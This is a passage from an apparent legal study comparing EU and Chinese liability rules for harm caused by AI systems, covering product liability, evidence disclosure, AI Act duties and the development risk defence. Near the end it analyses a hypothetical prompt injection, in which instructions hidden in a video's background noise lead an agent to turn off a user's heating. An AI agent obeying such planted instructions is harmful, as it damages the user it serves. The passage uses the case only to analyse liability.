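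Presuming fault would spare users from having to prove it without the test results, which the developer holds. But a developer that proves it was careful would still pay nothing, and Zhu's proposal covers only false personal information, so it would not help the owner of the flooded flat.

Some scholars would also limit how much a provider pays. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that damages for violations of personality rights, such as reputation, should be modest and should exclude later harm caused by the false content. Under Xu's approach, if a chatbot falsely told an employer that an applicant was a thief and he lost the job, the provider would not have to compensate him for the lost salary. Xu reasons that providers are usually only negligent and that a private conversation reaches few people. Neither reason would justify low compensation for a physical injury such as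 a broken leg, since the victim's medical bills do not depend on how many people saw the chat.

According to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), the Opinions allow courts to exempt a provider of free open-source code from liability if it has publicly explained the code's functions and safety risks. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defends this exemption in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), arguing that such a provider earns nothing from the code and cannot control what others do with it. Zheng, however, sees no need for a separate open-source defence. The provision is in the Opinions' section on intellectual property, so it is unclear whether a court would apply it to physical injuries.

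### What an injured person can recover

When Chinese product liability applies, it covers a different set of losses from the revised Directive. According to Chambers, an injured person can claim for personal injury, property damage and severe mental distress. Companies can also claim. If a defective control program in a machine burns down a factory, the factory's owner can claim for the building under Chinese product liability but not under the revised Directive.

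| Loss or remedy | EU: revised Directive | China: law in force | China: 2023 draft (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mental harm** | Medically recognised psychological harm | Severe mental distress | No specific rule |
| **Business property** | Not covered if used only for professional purposes | Covered | Covered |
| **The defective product itself** | Not covered | Usually a matter for the contract of sale | Not covered by the article on defective products |
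| **Lost data** | Covered if purely private | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| **Punitive damages** | No provision | Available for some knowing misconduct | Up to twice the loss |

Chinese law is harsher than the revised Directive on punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. In China, a victim can claim them if a defective product causes death or serious damage to health and the manufacturer either knowingly kept selling it or failed to take effective measures after discovering the defect. A robot maker that learned of a dangerous fault in its software and kept selling the robot could owe more than full compensation.

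People can sometimes sue before anyone is hurt. Chambers notes that if a defect endangers them, they can ask a court to order the manufacturer to remove the danger, for example by repairing or recalling the product. Consumer associations can also sue on behalf of many consumers. For a company with millions of users, such a claim could matter more than a single award of damages.

### Self-driving cars as a special case

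For cars, the Chinese legislature is considering a rule that does not depend on the definition of a product. In August 2026 it began reviewing a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would make carmakers or importers legally responsible for traffic violations that occur while a vehicle is driving itself, according to Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026). If a self-driving car runs a red light, the authorities could hold the carmaker, or the importer if the car is imported, responsible instead of the person in the passenger seat.

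Responsibility for a violation is separate from liability for an injury. If the car also hits a pedestrian, she still needs the rules on traffic accidents or product liability to obtain compensation, though an official finding that the car ran a red light would help her show that something was wrong with it. The Opinions cover such accidents, and according to 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), they also let victims sue the driver and the manufacturer together when a defect in a car with driver assistance and the driver's mistake cause the same harm.

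Under a special law, the legislature names the company that is liable for the car, so nobody has to argue about whether driving software is a product. But the legislature has to do this separately for each kind of AI system. The draft, which is not yet law, would not help someone injured by a chatbot or a household agent.

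## Proving a defect, and the weight of AI safety rules

Even under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective. With an AI system, the developer holds much of the evidence, including test results, usage logs and records of earlier failures. EU legislation gives claimants a way to obtain this evidence and sets out when courts must presume a defect. Chinese judges also ease the claimant's burden, but mostly through judicial practice, and China has no general procedure for disclosing documents.

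### The safety that the EU public may expect

Under Article 7 of the revised Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under recital 30, courts should ask what the public at large may expect. Marta, who took methotrexate daily because a chatbot told her to, therefore cannot prove a defect by showing that she trusted the chatbot more than most people do.

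Courts must consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product is defective. For an AI system, these include how the developer presents it, how people will foreseeably use it, which other products it will connect to and whether it can learn after release. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. If a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so supports a finding that it is defective. The same would apply to an AI system that monitors patients for epileptic seizures.

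None of this sets a maximum error rate. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year about doses of medicine, and one answer in 10,000, or 100 a year, is dangerous. A court could compare the chatbot with a pharmacist, competing chatbots, or a version that checks the official leaflet before stating a dose. Article 7 does not require any of these comparisons. It only rules out treating a product as defective "for the sole reason" that a better one exists or appears later. A developer that releases a more accurate model in March does not thereby admit that its January model was defective, though a court may still treat the comparison as one piece of evidence.

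People may expect more of products that carry especially high risks, such as life-sustaining medical devices. A court may find one of these products defective merely because it belongs to the same production series as one that another claimant has proved defective. This idea suits AI well, since everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same program. But the recital limits it to high-risk products, so a court might apply it to the software in an insulin pump but not to a general chatbot.

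### Getting hold of the developer's records

Under Article 9, Marta first has to present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible. Screenshots of the chat, the pharmacy's label and her hospital records should be enough. The German court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for the log of her conversation, complaints about wrong doses and the results of tests on medical questions. She could hardly ask for every test the developer ever ran, because the legislators wanted to prevent non-specific searches.

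The developer may have to prepare new documents from its existing material. If its test results consist of millions of raw entries, for example, the court can order it to extract those about methotrexate and present them in a form that a judge can understand. But recital 42 refers to compiling or classifying available evidence, which does not seem to include running new experiments. If the developer never tested questions about doses, Marta probably cannot use Article 9 to make it do so.

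Trade secrets do not exempt the developer from disclosure, but the court can limit who sees the documents, restrict attendance at hearings or hand over redacted copies. These precautions could also protect people outside the lawsuit, since a full record of the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals.

Marta may also have to hand over evidence, such as the rest of her chat history or the leaflet she later found, if the developer shows that it needs this evidence to defend itself. Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case. If she sues only a start-up that built a medication app on the developer's model, national law decides whether she can obtain the developer's records.

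### When an EU court presumes a defect

The European Parliament and Council left the burden of proof on the claimant but, in Article 10, required courts to presume a defect if any of these conditions is met:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The product violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage that the claimant suffered.
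- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
- Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, but shows that a defect is likely.

The legislators' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An AI agent that turns off the heating in an occupied house during a frost, against the owner's instructions, looks similar. A wrong dose is less obvious, because recognising it takes some medical knowledge.

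The condition about excessive difficulties will probably matter most for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology, as well as cases in which the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove causation. Marta has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove the difficulty or explain which features of the system create it.

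Suppose the experts in Marta's case think there is a 60 percent chance that a flaw in the model produced the wrong dose and a 40 percent chance that the chatbot displayed a misprinted web page. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, and Marta would lose under that standard. Under Article 10, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The Directive sets no percentage for "likely", but if a court took it to mean more likely than not, it would have to presume the defect.

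Similar rules apply to causation. Once Marta has established the defect, the court presumes the causal link if her injury is typical of that defect. Bone marrow damage is a typical result of taking methotrexate every day. A court must also presume the link if it is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that she had asked about a different medicine.

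These rules apply only to claims under the Directive, so Tomás cannot use them to recover the money his booking agent wasted.

### The claimant's path in China

In China, the user of a care robot that gives a wrong dose can probably rely on strict liability, while the user of a phone app will probably have to prove fault. According to Sun, under the Supreme People's Court's Opinions, judges should assess fault by considering the setting in which people use the AI, its degree of autonomy, transparency and potential risks, and the technical means of preventing harm.

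The robot's user must prove a defect, damage and causation, as in the EU. Under Article 46 of the Product Quality Law, a product is defective if it breaches a standard that protects people or property or, where no such standard exists, if it is unreasonably dangerous. Chambers reports that in practice courts combine the tests and also consider whether a product that meets the standard is as safe as a reasonable person would expect. According to Sun, the Opinions direct courts to consider an AI product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it. Article 7 of the revised Directive also includes the ability to learn, so the Chinese court guidance and the EU legislation are close on this point.

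The damage can include harm to the robot itself. The Product Quality Law leaves that loss to the contract of sale, but a September 2024 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court takes precedence. It lets a buyer claim in one suit for both the defective product and everything it damaged.

According to Chambers, Chinese courts adjust the burden of proof because ordinary consumers cannot analyse a complex product. Once the claimant presents initial evidence that the product may be defective and that damage occurred, courts tend to require the manufacturer or seller to prove that it is not defective. For causation, the claimant usually only has to show a connection between the defect and the injury, and the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if this is highly possible.

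In principle, Chinese practice is more generous to claimants than the EU rule. A Chinese claimant can shift the burden of proof by showing that a defect is possible, while Marta has to show that a defect is likely and that proving it is excessively difficult. But EU courts must apply Article 10, while Chinese judges only tend to shift the burden and may not do so in a case about unfamiliar technology. None of these Chinese practices depends on the 2023 draft, which is not law.

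### Expert inspection and missing documents

Technical disputes in Chinese courts often depend on an inspection. Either party can apply for one, or the court can order it. The parties agree on a qualified institution, or the court chooses one. Both sides may question the inspector and bring in their own experts. The losing party usually pays for the inspection.

Inspection works well for a cracked battery because the crack remains, but an AI system's error may not reappear. If a robot gives the wrong dose once in 1,000 conversations, an inspector who repeats the question 500 times has a 61 percent chance of never seeing the error (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). The inspector also needs the version that was running on the day of the injury, which an update may have replaced. The developer may have run the same question hundreds of thousands of times before release, so its records can be much more informative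 than a new inspection.

Chinese civil procedure gives the claimant only limited access to those records. Each party has to produce evidence for its own claims. A claimant who cannot obtain a particular item, such as the manufacturer's inspection report, can ask the court to collect it. If there are signs that the other side has the evidence and refuses without good reason to provide it, the court may presume that the claimant is right about the fact it concerns. A claimant who fears the company will delete its logs can also ask for a preservation order, in urgent cases even before suing. But she has to know roughly what the company holds to use these tools.

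The Opinions go further in two areas. *读懂最高法新规* (An Ranran, 2026) reports that after an accident involving a self-driving car or a car with driver assistance, the court can require whoever controls the data to provide true and complete event records. In copyright disputes, a developer that denies infringement must give evidence about its training data, its training process and the model's operation. 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) quotes Li Jian, a presiding judge of the Supreme People's Court, as saying that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence because the technology is complex and opaque. Someone injured by a robot that gives the wrong dose has the same difficulty, but neither rule covers that case.

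### Two emergency brakes, two results

Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts have sometimes reached different outcomes in disputes over harm from AI. Two cases about automatic emergency braking, which is meant to stop a car before a collision, show that the outcome can depend heavily on what the manufacturer told its customers. Both are in the People's Court Case Database as "Cases for Reference", so other judges may draw on them, but they carry less weight than Guiding Cases.

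In the earlier case, which reached a district court in Huaihua in 2021, a consumer had bought an electric car because of the seller's claims about its emergency brake, which turned out to have substantial limitations. The seller pointed to the manual, which described the system as an aid that could not replace the driver. The court still held that the brake fell short of the safety consumers could reasonably expect, posed an unreasonable danger and made the car defective.

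In a 2023 case about another car, the Taizhou Intermediate People's Court found that the emergency brake could not detect certain targets in specific situations. The manual had clearly informed buyers of that risk. The court decided that a technical limitation the manufacturer had clearly disclosed was not an unreasonable danger, and that the car was not defective.

The decisions are compatible. The Huaihua seller made a promise in its advertising and tried to withdraw it through a general notice in the manual, while the Taizhou buyers could read about the specific weakness at issue in the lawsuit. Chambers concludes that Chinese courts are cautious about what consumers may expect of new technology and may not treat a clearly disclosed limitation as a defect. By that logic, a company that advertises a care robot as a reliable medical assistant should not count on small print about possible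 errors. A specific warning that the robot confuses daily and weekly doses would protect the company better, though a court might not accept such a dangerous fault in a robot for elderly patients.

EU law gives warnings less weight. They affect what the public may expect of a product but cannot make up for a defect. The Taizhou manufacturer might still have won in Germany, because the public does not expect an emergency brake to recognise every object. But it would have had to defend the brake's actual performance rather than rely on the manual alone.

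The Opinions add a separate remedy for misleading advertising. If a carmaker or seller exaggerates a car's level of automation and harms consumers' interests, consumers can sue under civil and consumer law. Liu Xi (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！*, gives "quasi-L3" as an example of this. L3 cars can drive themselves under certain conditions, and "quasi-L3" suggests that cars that only assist the driver have that ability.

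If a defective brake and an inattentive driver together cause an accident, the Opinions apply a Civil Code rule under which the manufacturer and the driver each pay their own share, or equal shares if the court cannot determine them. An injured pedestrian may therefore lose part of her compensation if the driver cannot pay. EU law protects her better here, because Article 13 does not let the manufacturer pay less when a third party contributed to the injury.

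### Whether breaking the AI Act proves a defect

In the EU, a claimant who shows that a product violates a mandatory safety requirement does not need to prove the defect in any other way, as long as the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, is an obvious place to look for such requirements.

The Act's strictest rules on product design apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that selects job applicants or forms part of a medical device. These rules require risk management, adequate accuracy, human oversight and automatic logs. They fit the presumption well, and Recital 46 of the revised Directive mentions products that lack a legally required means of recording their operation. But legislators have postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety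 laws already regulate. Until then, a claimant cannot base the presumption on them, but she can still use safety rules from other laws, such as those on medical devices.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. All providers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

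The copyright and transparency duties are hardly safety requirements. Article 55 is harder to classify. It is mandatory, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and safety. But it regulates the provider's conduct, while Article 10 of the Directive concerns whether the product complies, and a provider can skip an evaluation and still release a harmless model. The definition of systemic risk also concerns effects that can spread on a large scale, so it is doubtful that Article 55 was written to protect an individual patient from a wrong dose.

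A different injury would make a stronger case. Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without testing whether it can help with cyberattacks, and criminals use it to disable insulin pumps across several countries. The patients' injuries would then result from the risk that Article 55 was meant to control, so a court could reasonably presume a defect. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by proving that the model gave the attackers no real help. No court has yet decided whether Article 55 can support the presumption.

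The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, cannot trigger the presumption by itself because it is voluntary. Companies may sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or show this in another way. Meta refused to sign when the Code appeared but must still comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter deals mainly with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, so it offers little guidance on doses of medicine.

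It can still influence a case. A signatory that skips a test it promised to run may also have breached Article 55, unless it took an equivalent measure. Courts consider all the circumstances, so they can ask whether the developer's public commitments led people to expect a certain level of safety.

Breaking the AI Act can hurt a developer in a liability claim, but complying with it does not give equivalent protection. Under Article 11 of the Directive, compliance frees a manufacturer from liability only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect, as when a statute requires the feature that causes the injury. The AI Act lets developers choose their own safeguards, so this defence will rarely apply.

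### Filing and standards in China

Chinese regulators examine many generative AI services before the public can use them. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to companies and research institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to that public.

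The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. It covers training data, model security and the content of answers. Evaluators ask the model a sample of test questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. Much of the standard concerns politically prohibited content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, but it also lists unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

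A service that fails this standard is not automatically a defective product. The Hangzhou Internet Court does not consider such a service a product, and the standard is recommended ("GB/T") rather than mandatory ("GB"). Article 46 does not expressly limit the first test of defect to mandatory standards, so a claimant injured by a robot could try to invoke a recommended one. She would still need to show that it protects personal safety or property, which only part of the generative AI standard does.

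Passing the assessment does not make a provider immune from claims either. For products, Chambers calls compliance with regulation "only a bottom line". In a fault case, a completed assessment is evidence that the provider took care, but the Hangzhou court also looked at the provider's warnings and efforts to improve accuracy. Passing a test that allows one answer in ten to fail would be a weak defence to a claim that the provider ignored a known danger to patients.

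Standards for cars have a more direct effect. China has had a recommended standard for emergency brakes since 2021, but the courts in Huaihua and Taizhou decided their cases by asking whether there was an unreasonable danger. In February 2025 a draft national standard, *轻型汽车自动紧急制动系统技术要求及试验方法* (2025), proposed replacing it with mandatory requirements for light vehicles. Liu reports that a mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 for systems that help with steering and speed while the driver stays in control. A claimant whose car violates that standard's safety requirements will be able to prove a defect without debating what consumers expect.

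### What internal tests are worth in court

A developer's test records can help either side, depending on whether the court applies strict or fault liability.

| The developer's conduct | EU: revised Directive | China, law in force: AI in a physical product | China, law in force: chatbot under fault liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the danger and released anyway** | Strong evidence of a defect | Strong evidence of a defect; punitive damages possible after death or serious injury | Strong evidence of fault |
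| **Tested carefully but missed it** | No excuse, unless the development risk defence applies | No excuse, unless the development risk defence applies | Evidence of proper care |
| **Never tested for it** | Nothing to disclose, but the court may still have to presume a defect | The burden may still shift after initial evidence | Evidence of fault, especially if other developers run such tests |
| **Withholds relevant records** | Court presumes a defect if disclosure was due | Court may presume the disputed fact | Court may presume the disputed fact |

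Suppose the chatbot's developer asked the model Marta's question 2,000 times before release and found six dangerous answers, a rate of 0.3 percent. In Germany, she can ask for those results as soon as her claim is plausible, and they would be strong evidence of the defect. A Chinese user of the same chatbot would need the results even more, because she has to prove fault and the six answers show that the developer knew of the danger, but she has a weaker right to see them. In China, the records could also help the developer, for example if they showed that it had added a safeguard and repeated the test without getting a dangerous answer.

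Safety regulation helps claimants identify which documents to request. A claimant in the EU knows that the provider of a model with systemic risk must document its evaluations, even though the AI Act gives the public no right to read them. In China, a provider that has filed its service will have a security assessment, which a claimant can name when she asks the court to collect evidence. Either document may omit the failure that injured her. The most useful record may be of an engineer's informal test of one dangerous question, but no regulator required that test, and a company worried about disclosure might prefer not to write it down.

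Ji Xuehong, who studies the car industry at North China University of Technology, told Liu that the party with more information should carry more of the burden of proof. Ji added that manufacturers can also use driving data to clear themselves, for instance by proving that the driver ignored a request to take over. AI developers could use conversation logs in the same way, but only if they keep the logs long enough. An EU claimant has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The period in China is also three years. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, neither side can use them in a suit filed later.

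## The EU defence for defects nobody could have discovered

Under the revised Directive, a developer that tested its model carefully but missed a dangerous flaw is normally still liable for the harm it causes. The main exception is the development risk defence, which covers defects that science could not reveal. For AI, whether the defence applies depends heavily on how broadly or narrowly a court describes the defect. Researchers have known for years that chatbots invent facts, but nobody can predict every fact a chatbot will invent.

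### What the developer has to prove

The defence is in Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It matters only once the claimant has established the defect, the damage and the causal link, by proof or through a presumption. The developer must then prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and is liable if the evidence leaves the judge undecided.

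Another defence in the same article, for defects that arose after release, only requires the manufacturer to show that the defect probably arose then. The development risk defence does not lower the standard of proof in this way, so the ordinary standard in national law applies. That standard is hard to meet because the developer has to prove that nothing in the whole of science could have revealed the defect. The Commission's 2022 proposal reserved the defence for manufacturers, according to *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024). The final text opens it to every economic operator, including a company that imports care robots from China.

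The relevant time is the product's release or the period in which the manufacturer still controlled it. Knowledge that emerges after release may therefore count against a developer for as long as the developer can update its model.

The defence applies only if the defect was impossible to discover, so a maker cannot rely on it merely because nobody had discovered the defect. Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957, which pregnant women took for nausea and which caused malformations in 4,000 babies. He writes that the laboratory marketed it without animal or human trials. If the trials available at the time would have revealed the danger, the maker could not have used the defence, even though nobody knew of the danger when sales began. Likewise, a developer that skips a routine safety test cannot use the defence if the test would have revealed the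 defect.

### Whose knowledge counts

The 1985 directive contained nearly the same defence, and the leading case on it is still the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. Britain's version of the defence, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, depended on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission sued because it thought this wording would excuse any manufacturer that took its industry's standard precautions, and so turn strict liability into liability for negligence.

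The Court confirmed that the test is objective. It depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what precautions its industry took. But the Commission still lost, because the British Act put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, did not limit the knowledge that counted, and required judges to interpret it in line with the directive. The Commission also could not name any British judgment that had got the test wrong.

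Recital 52 of the revised Directive repeats the objective test. A start-up with five employees must therefore measure itself against the best AI safety research in the world, and no developer can excuse itself by showing that all its competitors skipped the same check. The Hangzhou Internet Court's fault standard is much more lenient on this point because it considers the technical measures common in the industry.

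The knowledge must, however, have been accessible, and the Court left national courts to decide what that means. In a non-binding opinion to the judges, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro gave an example that *A vs National Blood Authority* (2001), the English judgment on infected blood, quotes at length. An American researcher publishes a study in an international English-language journal, while a researcher in Manchuria publishes similar work in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know the Manchurian study. But if the knowledge is accessible, one scientist's warning is enough to make the risk foreseeable, even if all the others disagree.

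Distance and language matter much less today because, as an article on the legal commentary website Mondaq points out, anyone can find a Chinese journal and translate it within seconds. The difficulty now is the volume of research. A search for measles and encephalitis would have returned a few hundred papers in 2000, but it returned tens of thousands when the article appeared, many of them unreliable. AI developers face a similar problem with preprints, blog posts and forum threads. A developer could argue that a warning in an obscure thread had no realistic chance of reaching it, since Tesauro's test allows for how information circulates. The article suggests that companies use AI to search the literature, and an AI company would struggle to argue that this is impractical.

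The defence is harder to apply to secret research. In the blood case, Mr Justice Burton suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal might be unpublished research kept within one company's laboratory. Suppose a frontier developer has privately discovered that a certain training method makes models give dangerous medical advice. A competitor using the same method might still rely on the defence, but the developer could hardly do so. It might argue that its actual knowledge is irrelevant under recital 52, but its own test results would show that the defect could be discovered, and a claimant could ask for them under Article 9.

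### Known dangers that nobody can locate

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1995), ruled on a case in which a bottle of mineral water exploded on 27 June 1990 as a nine-year-old girl was about to pick it up. A hairline crack in the glass caused the explosion. The bottler had inspected its returnable bottles in seven ways, using the latest technology, but missed the crack.

The bottler argued that nobody could have found the crack. According to the English translation in *A vs National Blood Authority*, the German court replied that consumers expect a bottle to have no damage, even microscopic, that could make it explode, whether or not the bottler can detect it. The development risk defence also failed, because people had long known that refilled bottles of fizzy drinks can explode. HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996), a circular from Germany's accident insurers, reprints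 the court's official summary, which limits the defence to design defects and excludes manufacturing defects such as the crack.

Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1997), reached a similar result in a case where the screw cap of a mineral water bottle flew off. It held that it did not matter whether the manufacturer could have avoided or detected the fault. In a judgment about an exploding bottle, published by JUSLINE, the court explained that a development risk exists only if nobody could have recognised, when the product was released, that the characteristic in question was dangerous.

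The English case concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products since March 1988. About one bag of blood in a hundred carried the virus. Doctors knew of the risk but rarely mentioned it to patients, and for much of that period no test could identify the infected bags. The blood authorities argued that the defence covered them because they could not have found the virus in the particular bag that infected a patient. They pointed out that the directive used the words "the existence of the defect", and that a neighbouring defence clearly referred to a defect in the individual product.

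Burton rejected this argument. In his view, the defect was the general problem that some blood carried hepatitis, and the defence protected manufacturers only against unknown risks. Once a risk is known, a manufacturer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk. Unlike the German court, he thought the defence could also cover manufacturing defects, but only until accessible information reveals the problem.

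According to the law-report summary of *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001), the judge also concluded that, if the individual bag did matter, the infection was discoverable from 1 March 1990. Yet the first screening test found only about 30 percent of infections with some variants of the virus. This suggests that an imperfect test can be enough to make a defect discoverable, so a developer might lose the defence even if its safety tests reveal a dangerous behaviour only some of the time.

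A court in Amsterdam took a different approach in 1999, in the case of a patient infected with HIV by screened blood. The donor had caught the virus too recently for the test to detect it, and the blood supplier put the risk at one in a million. The court found the blood defective but accepted the defence because the supplier could not practically have used a more sensitive test. The decision is hard to reconcile with the German and English judgments, because the risk was known and only the infected bag was impossible to find. Burton doubted whether the parties had argued the point.

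The revised Directive does not settle the disagreement. Article 11 refers to whether "the defectiveness could be discovered", which can mean a type of danger or a flaw in one item. The German and English reading, that it means a type of danger, makes more sense. Otherwise the defence would cover every manufacturer that did its best to find the faulty items, and strict liability would differ little from fault liability. German courts are also likely to follow this reading. An English judgment can only persuade them, but Betriebs-Berater's *BGH* (2013), a law journal's report of a case about a water heater, shows that their own highest civil court has kept to this approach, considering the general risk of the chosen design rather than the specific defect. The court relied on the bottle judgment and on a case about airbags that inflated when they should not have, reported in DGUV's *Zur Haftung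 eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009).

### A false answer from a chatbot

Marta's chatbot told her to take methotrexate, a weekly medicine, every day. The developer might argue that nobody can check every possible question, and that no researcher had reported this mistake about methotrexate. The bottler made essentially the same argument about the crack in its bottle. But false answers are among the best-known weaknesses of chatbots, and the developer's notice under the chat window that answers can be wrong shows that it knew this.

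The German distinction between design and manufacturing defects does not help the developer. A manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, makes one unit differ from others of the same design. Everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot uses the same model, so the flaw looks like a design defect. The defence can in principle apply to design defects, but here the general risk of the design was known.

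It would do better to argue that the chatbot was not defective. Burton accepted that a product with a known danger may not be defective if the public is fully aware of the danger and accepts it, as with alcohol. As a weakness becomes better known, it is harder to call it undiscoverable but easier to argue that nobody was entitled to expect a product without it. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but that does not mean they accept a potentially fatal answer to an ordinary question about a medicine.

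### A known type of bypass in a new form

Attackers can plant instructions in the web pages, emails and documents that AI agents read, and get the agents to follow them. Suppose the developer of Tomás's agent has blocked every known way of hiding such instructions in text. An attacker hides one in the background noise of a video, using a method no researcher has described. The agent plays the video and turns off Tomás's heating, and the pipes burst.

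The developer has a good argument if the defect is described as "obeys instructions hidden in background noise", because nobody knew of it. But everyone in the field knew of the broader defect, "obeys instructions planted by strangers". Burton's insistence on the general problem favours the broader description, though he did not have to decide how broad it may be. Infected blood is a fairly clear category, while attacks on AI systems can be grouped in many ways.

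Tesauro wrote in his opinion that a manufacturer must bear foreseeable risks because it can respond to them with more research or with insurance. So a court could ask whether an expert who knew of the danger would have known what to test or guard against. Here the expert would have, because anyone who knows that attackers plant instructions can expect them to look for new hiding places, and could make the agent ask Tomás before it turns off the heating in winter, whatever the source of the instruction. On this approach the defence should fail, although no court has yet applied it to AI. The attacker's part in the accident would not reduce the developer's liability to Tomás.

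A description can also be too broad under the same test. An engineer who knows only that "AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly" does not know what to look for. If such a general warning defeated the defence, the maker of a new medicine could never use the defence either, since everyone knows that medicines can have unknown side effects.

### A behaviour no researcher had described

Suppose a care robot occasionally skips a dose of medicine for patients who have just thanked it, because its model accidentally learned in training to link politeness with the end of a task. No paper, company report or forum post has described anything similar, and the robot passed all the usual tests.

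This is the developer's best case, but the developer still has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. The patient might reply that the method already existed, since an engineer could have compared polite conversations with impolite ones in an afternoon. The developer would answer that nobody had any reason to make that comparison. Burton's judgment quotes an early comment on the 1985 directive by Simon Whittaker, an Oxford lawyer, that supports the developer. In Whittaker's example, the defence applies to a drug that nobody could test for a certain effect because nobody had reason to suspect that effect.

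Izquierdo Grau would refuse the defence even here. He argues that unpredictability is an implicit risk of every product that contains AI, and therefore not an unknown one. He also argues that a self-driving car is fairly predictable, because it bases its decisions on data from its own journeys and from other cars in the fleet. These arguments are hard to reconcile, since the first relies on AI being unpredictable and the second on its being predictable enough.

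His argument about unpredictability has some support in recital 32, on products that can develop unexpected behaviour. But it would make the defence almost useless for AI, and the legislators, who expressly made software a product, did not exclude software from the defence. A court is more likely to allow the defence in the robot case but interpret it narrowly. Even then, the developer could rely on it only for a short time, because the danger is known once someone publishes a report of the first skipped dose.

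### How a member state can exclude the defence

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have required every member state to offer the defence. Governments objected, and in June 2023 the Council, which represents them, restored their right to exclude it. Article 18 of the final text treats old and new exclusions differently.

A member state may keep an existing exclusion, however broad, if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. The article does not say what happens if a state misses the date. For a new or amended exclusion, the European Union set three conditions:

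- It must be limited to specific categories of products.
- It must serve a public interest, such as public health or public security.
- It must be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose and no broader than necessary.

The government must send the Commission its draft with a justification and then wait six months, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. The opinion is not binding, but a government that ignored it would risk being sued, as Britain was in the 1990s. A state that notified a new exclusion on 10 December 2026 might have to wait until June 2027 to adopt it.

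An exclusion for AI is therefore possible. Izquierdo Grau considers the option essential for this reason, though he worries that manufacturers will face different rules in different countries. "All AI systems" might be too broad to count as a specific category, because so many products now contain AI. An exclusion for AI systems that advise patients about medicines would be easier to justify on grounds of public health.

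No government appears to have proposed one so far. The table combines two surveys, Reed Smith's and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), with older exclusions mentioned by Izquierdo Grau and in the English blood judgment. Germany passed its Act in October 2026, as Januschewsky reports. Both surveys had appeared by then, so for Germany the table describes the defence as it stood in the bill.

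| Member state | Stage of the new law | Development risk defence | Would AI developers lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finland** | Bill | Excluded for all products | Yes |
| **Hungary** | Adopted | Kept, but limited for medicines used as instructed | No |
| **Germany** | Adopted in October 2026, after both surveys | Kept in the bill, except for genetic engineering products | No, going by the bill |
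| **Croatia, Lithuania** | Adopted | No exclusion reported | Apparently not |
| **Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Sweden** | Bills or drafts | Kept | No |
| **Luxembourg** | No public draft | Excluded under the old rules, as of 2001 | Yes, if it keeps the exclusion |
| **Spain** | No public draft | Excluded under the old rules for medicines and food | No |
| **France** | Preparatory work | Excluded under the old rules for blood products and medicines | No |

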